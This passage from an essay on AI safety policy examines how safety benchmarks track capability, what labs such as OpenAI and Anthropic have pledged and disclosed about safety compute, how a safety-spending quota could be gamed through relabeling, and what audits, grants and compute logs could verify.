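Ren and colleagues measured this in 2024. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score captured about 71 per cent of that variation. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. For comparison, the average correlation between pairs of capability tests was 67.5 per cent.

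| Test | What it is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It does not repeat common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | It is not biased | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It is not biased | −37.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
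| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help make a weapon | −87.5% |

A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA were more closely correlated with scores on the capability tests than the capability scores were with one another. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety tests they examined were correlated with capability in this way. If a government had paid labs for higher TruthfulQA scores, a lab could have collected the money by training a larger model.

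"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. It suggests several causes, including company publicity and researchers who describe their work as safety to please grantmakers. The paper's correlations between safety benchmark scores and general capabilities do not test these explanations.

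These results are dated, because the models are from 2024 or earlier. Newer studies still find measurement problems, though more complicated ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them for safety. Tests meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Some of that disagreement may be reasonable, since a word such as "bias" covers several things. But accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release commercial models.

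Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that a model can do well on one safety test without making any judgment. The test, R-Judge, shows a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each was safe. The official score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records the model catches. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" is right 52.7 per cent of the time and catches every unsafe record, which gives

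F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

This strategy beat five of the 21 real models tested. It would have scored 0.5, no better than a coin toss, on a metric that weights safe and unsafe records equally.

The link with capability also depended on the scoring. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also did better on the equal-weight score (a correlation of 0.71), but they were barely better at recognising safe records as safe (0.16). AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, bases its score on how much of the task the agent completes, so an agent too weak to finish can look safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came out safest on AgentHarm but wrongly called 96 per cent of R-Judge's safe records unsafe. Wang and colleagues stress that the tests target different behaviours and need not agree. But if a government used one of them to decide payments,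 its choice of test would affect which labs it rewarded.

Even with better tests, it would be unclear what counts as a good result. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. A government could therefore see every lab's safety score fall even though they had all worked harder on safety.

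### What labs have promised and disclosed

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the compute it had secured so far to a new team, Superalignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

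The promise might have meant little even if OpenAI had kept it, because the 20 per cent applied to the compute the company had secured by 2023. A company whose compute had since grown tenfold could honour such a pledge with 2 per cent of its current total. OpenAI had also named no outside body to check its compliance. The public learned of the shortfall from people who knew the team.

In September 2026 Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figure covers one week, and Anthropic sorted the work into categories itself. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary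 on a Korean developers' forum, notes that outsiders previously could not check how much a frontier lab spent on safety research. To verify the new figure, they would need Anthropic's definitions of each category and access to rerun its sorting program on a random sample of the work.

Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6 per cent does not measure its whole safety effort (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). Suppose a lab spends $80 million on research compute and $20 million on researchers, and safety gets 6 per cent of the compute and a quarter of the researchers. Safety then gets 9.8 per cent of the money. A quota that counts only compute would push this lab to run bigger safety experiments than it needs, or to relabel other experiments as safety, when hiring more safety researchers might do more good.

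### What a 30 per cent quota would buy

Suppose a lab has a research budget of $1 billion and spends 6 per cent of it, $60 million, on safety. A new rule requires 30 per cent. The lab then reports $300 million, but some of that is for work it used to report under another heading.

| Relabeled share of the reported sum | Reported safety spending | Real safety spending | Real increase |
|---|---|---|---|
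| None | $300m | $300m | $240m |
| A quarter | $300m | $225m | $165m |
| Half | $300m | $150m | $90m |
| Four fifths | $300m | $60m | None |

If a quarter of the reported safety spending is relabeled from other work, close to the 24.2 per cent that Chen, Liu and colleagues estimated for Chinese research, the real safety share is 22.5 per cent. That is below the 30 per cent quota but still nearly four times what the lab spent before. The government could try to reach a real 30 per cent by setting the quota at 40, but a higher quota would also give the lab more reason to relabel.

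The rate may be higher in AI than among Chinese manufacturers, because most of its causes would probably be stronger. One cause was a lack of promising projects, and a lab that must raise its safety spending fivefold in a year or two could quickly run out of good projects and qualified people. Safety work is also much harder to distinguish from capability work than research is from office costs.

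Other differences should make relabeling less common. A government would have only a handful of frontier labs to inspect, compared with the thousands of firms that apply for China's tax cut, and large computing jobs leave records. Many safety researchers also care about the work for its own sake and may speak out when a company breaks its word, as some did at OpenAI.

The record of subsidised research and unused scrubbers supports a prediction about what would happen if a government set a 30 per cent safety quota and checked only the labs' own reports. The labs would probably report meeting the quota within a year or two. Real safety spending would rise too, but by much less than reported, and most of the work counted as safety would have commercial value, such as human-feedback training, reliability testing and monitoring of customers. Work that no customer pays for would grow least. Researchers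 could test this by repeating Delaney and colleagues' count a few years into the quota. If the share of papers on neglected subjects had risen along with reported spending, the prediction would be wrong.

### Safety money without a quota

Labs already do some safety work for their own reasons. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and usefulness, and in Tsoy's model competition adds to the pressure. No legal quota required Anthropic's 6 per cent. A quota would therefore partly fund, or be credited with, work already under way. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, a weak safety rule reduced total safety investment. Tsoy's model does not reproduce this result, so economists disagree even about the direction of the effect.

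Governments can also buy safety work directly. Expert reviewers can consider whether a research proposal addresses a real danger and whether a company would have paid for the work anyway, which an accountant can't tell from an invoice. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for outside researchers. Reviewers can still be misled, and Ren and colleagues name grant applications as a place where capability work passes for safety. But a panel that reads 50 proposals is more likely to notice this than an official who only checks what percentage of a subsidy was spent on safety.

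Delaney and colleagues identify three subjects that companies have little reason to study: test models deliberately made to misbehave, interactions between AI systems, and systems built to be safe from the start. Public money spent on these subjects is least likely to duplicate work that companies already fund.

State testing institutes avoid part of the problem because their own staff do the work, but their budgets are small. Congress provided up to $10 million in its 2024 budget to set up the US AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop. Almeida (2026) reports $6 million in Senate appropriations for its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, alongside $150 million for a government science cloud. In the example above, one lab under a quota would add $165 million of real safety spending even after relabeling a quarter of the total, which is more than 27 times the Center's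 $6 million. Grants and institutes are easier to trust, but a quota that allows some relabeling could still direct far more money to safety.

### What a funder could check

China's scrubbers began to run reliably when the state paid for running time and metered it. A government that wants to pay AI labs for safety results also needs a way to measure them. It could pay only for the part of a safety test score that capability doesn't explain. If models of similar capability average 70 on a test and a lab's model scores 78, the government would pay the lab for 8 points. Ren and colleagues recommend building this correction into tests, because researchers in an earlier field started with corrected scores and gradually stopped using them.

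Payment for results works best for preventing misuse, because a government can hire experts to attack a model's safeguards and pay the lab more the longer the safeguards hold. No comparable test exists for the risk that developers lose control of a very capable system. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, rewarding only the work on misuse could draw people away from the work on control.

Outside evaluators can look at things that tests miss, including how staff spend their time. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators could interview researchers and ask what a project was for before anyone labelled it safety work. But a lab can stop inviting evaluators. China's research tax cut, which lets applicants choose their own auditors, shows how weak such an arrangement can be. A government could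 appoint and pay the evaluators instead.

Compute logs are the most developed proposal. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Under Dean and Larsen's plan, a company logs every computing job with its owner, code and data. People and AI programs then sort the jobs by whether they advance capability. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor checks them.

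The plan counts any job that helps both safety and capability as capability. A lab could not fill its safety share with human-feedback training, because that training also improves the product. But the rule also discourages useful safety work that helps a product. Dean and Larsen accept that the definition has many edge cases and name misclassification as one of the main ways to cheat.

Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't advance capability, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a quarter of the compute labeled this way were mislabeled, the chance that the sample contained no mislabeled projects would be 0.75³⁰, about 1 in 5,600. Sampling therefore works very well if readers can recognise a mislabeled project from its description. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance that all 30 pass rises to 47 per cent. The method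 is limited by how well readers can judge what the work is for, as it was when Chinese officials inspected the fake Hanxin chip.

Dean and Larsen believe that extra safeguards could keep the error in such audits to about 6 per cent even when a company tries hard to cheat. If they mean 6 per cent of all compute, that would be accurate enough to verify a large cut in capability research, but the error would be larger than the 4 per cent their example company devotes to research that doesn't advance capability. Compute logs may therefore be better for enforcing a maximum on capability research than a minimum on safety research. The logs also don't cover researchers, who matter more in safety work than processors do. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and later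 in financial disclosures.

Giving safety grants directly to independent researchers follows Holmström and Milgrom's advice to assign measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A university group with a safety grant has no product team whose costs it could relabel as safety, and no launch date to distract it. The funder can check who received the money, whether they also work for a lab, and what they published. But independent researchers usually lack access to the strongest models, and some dangers appear only in those. A government that subsidises a lab's compute could require the lab, in return, to give these researchers access to its models before release.
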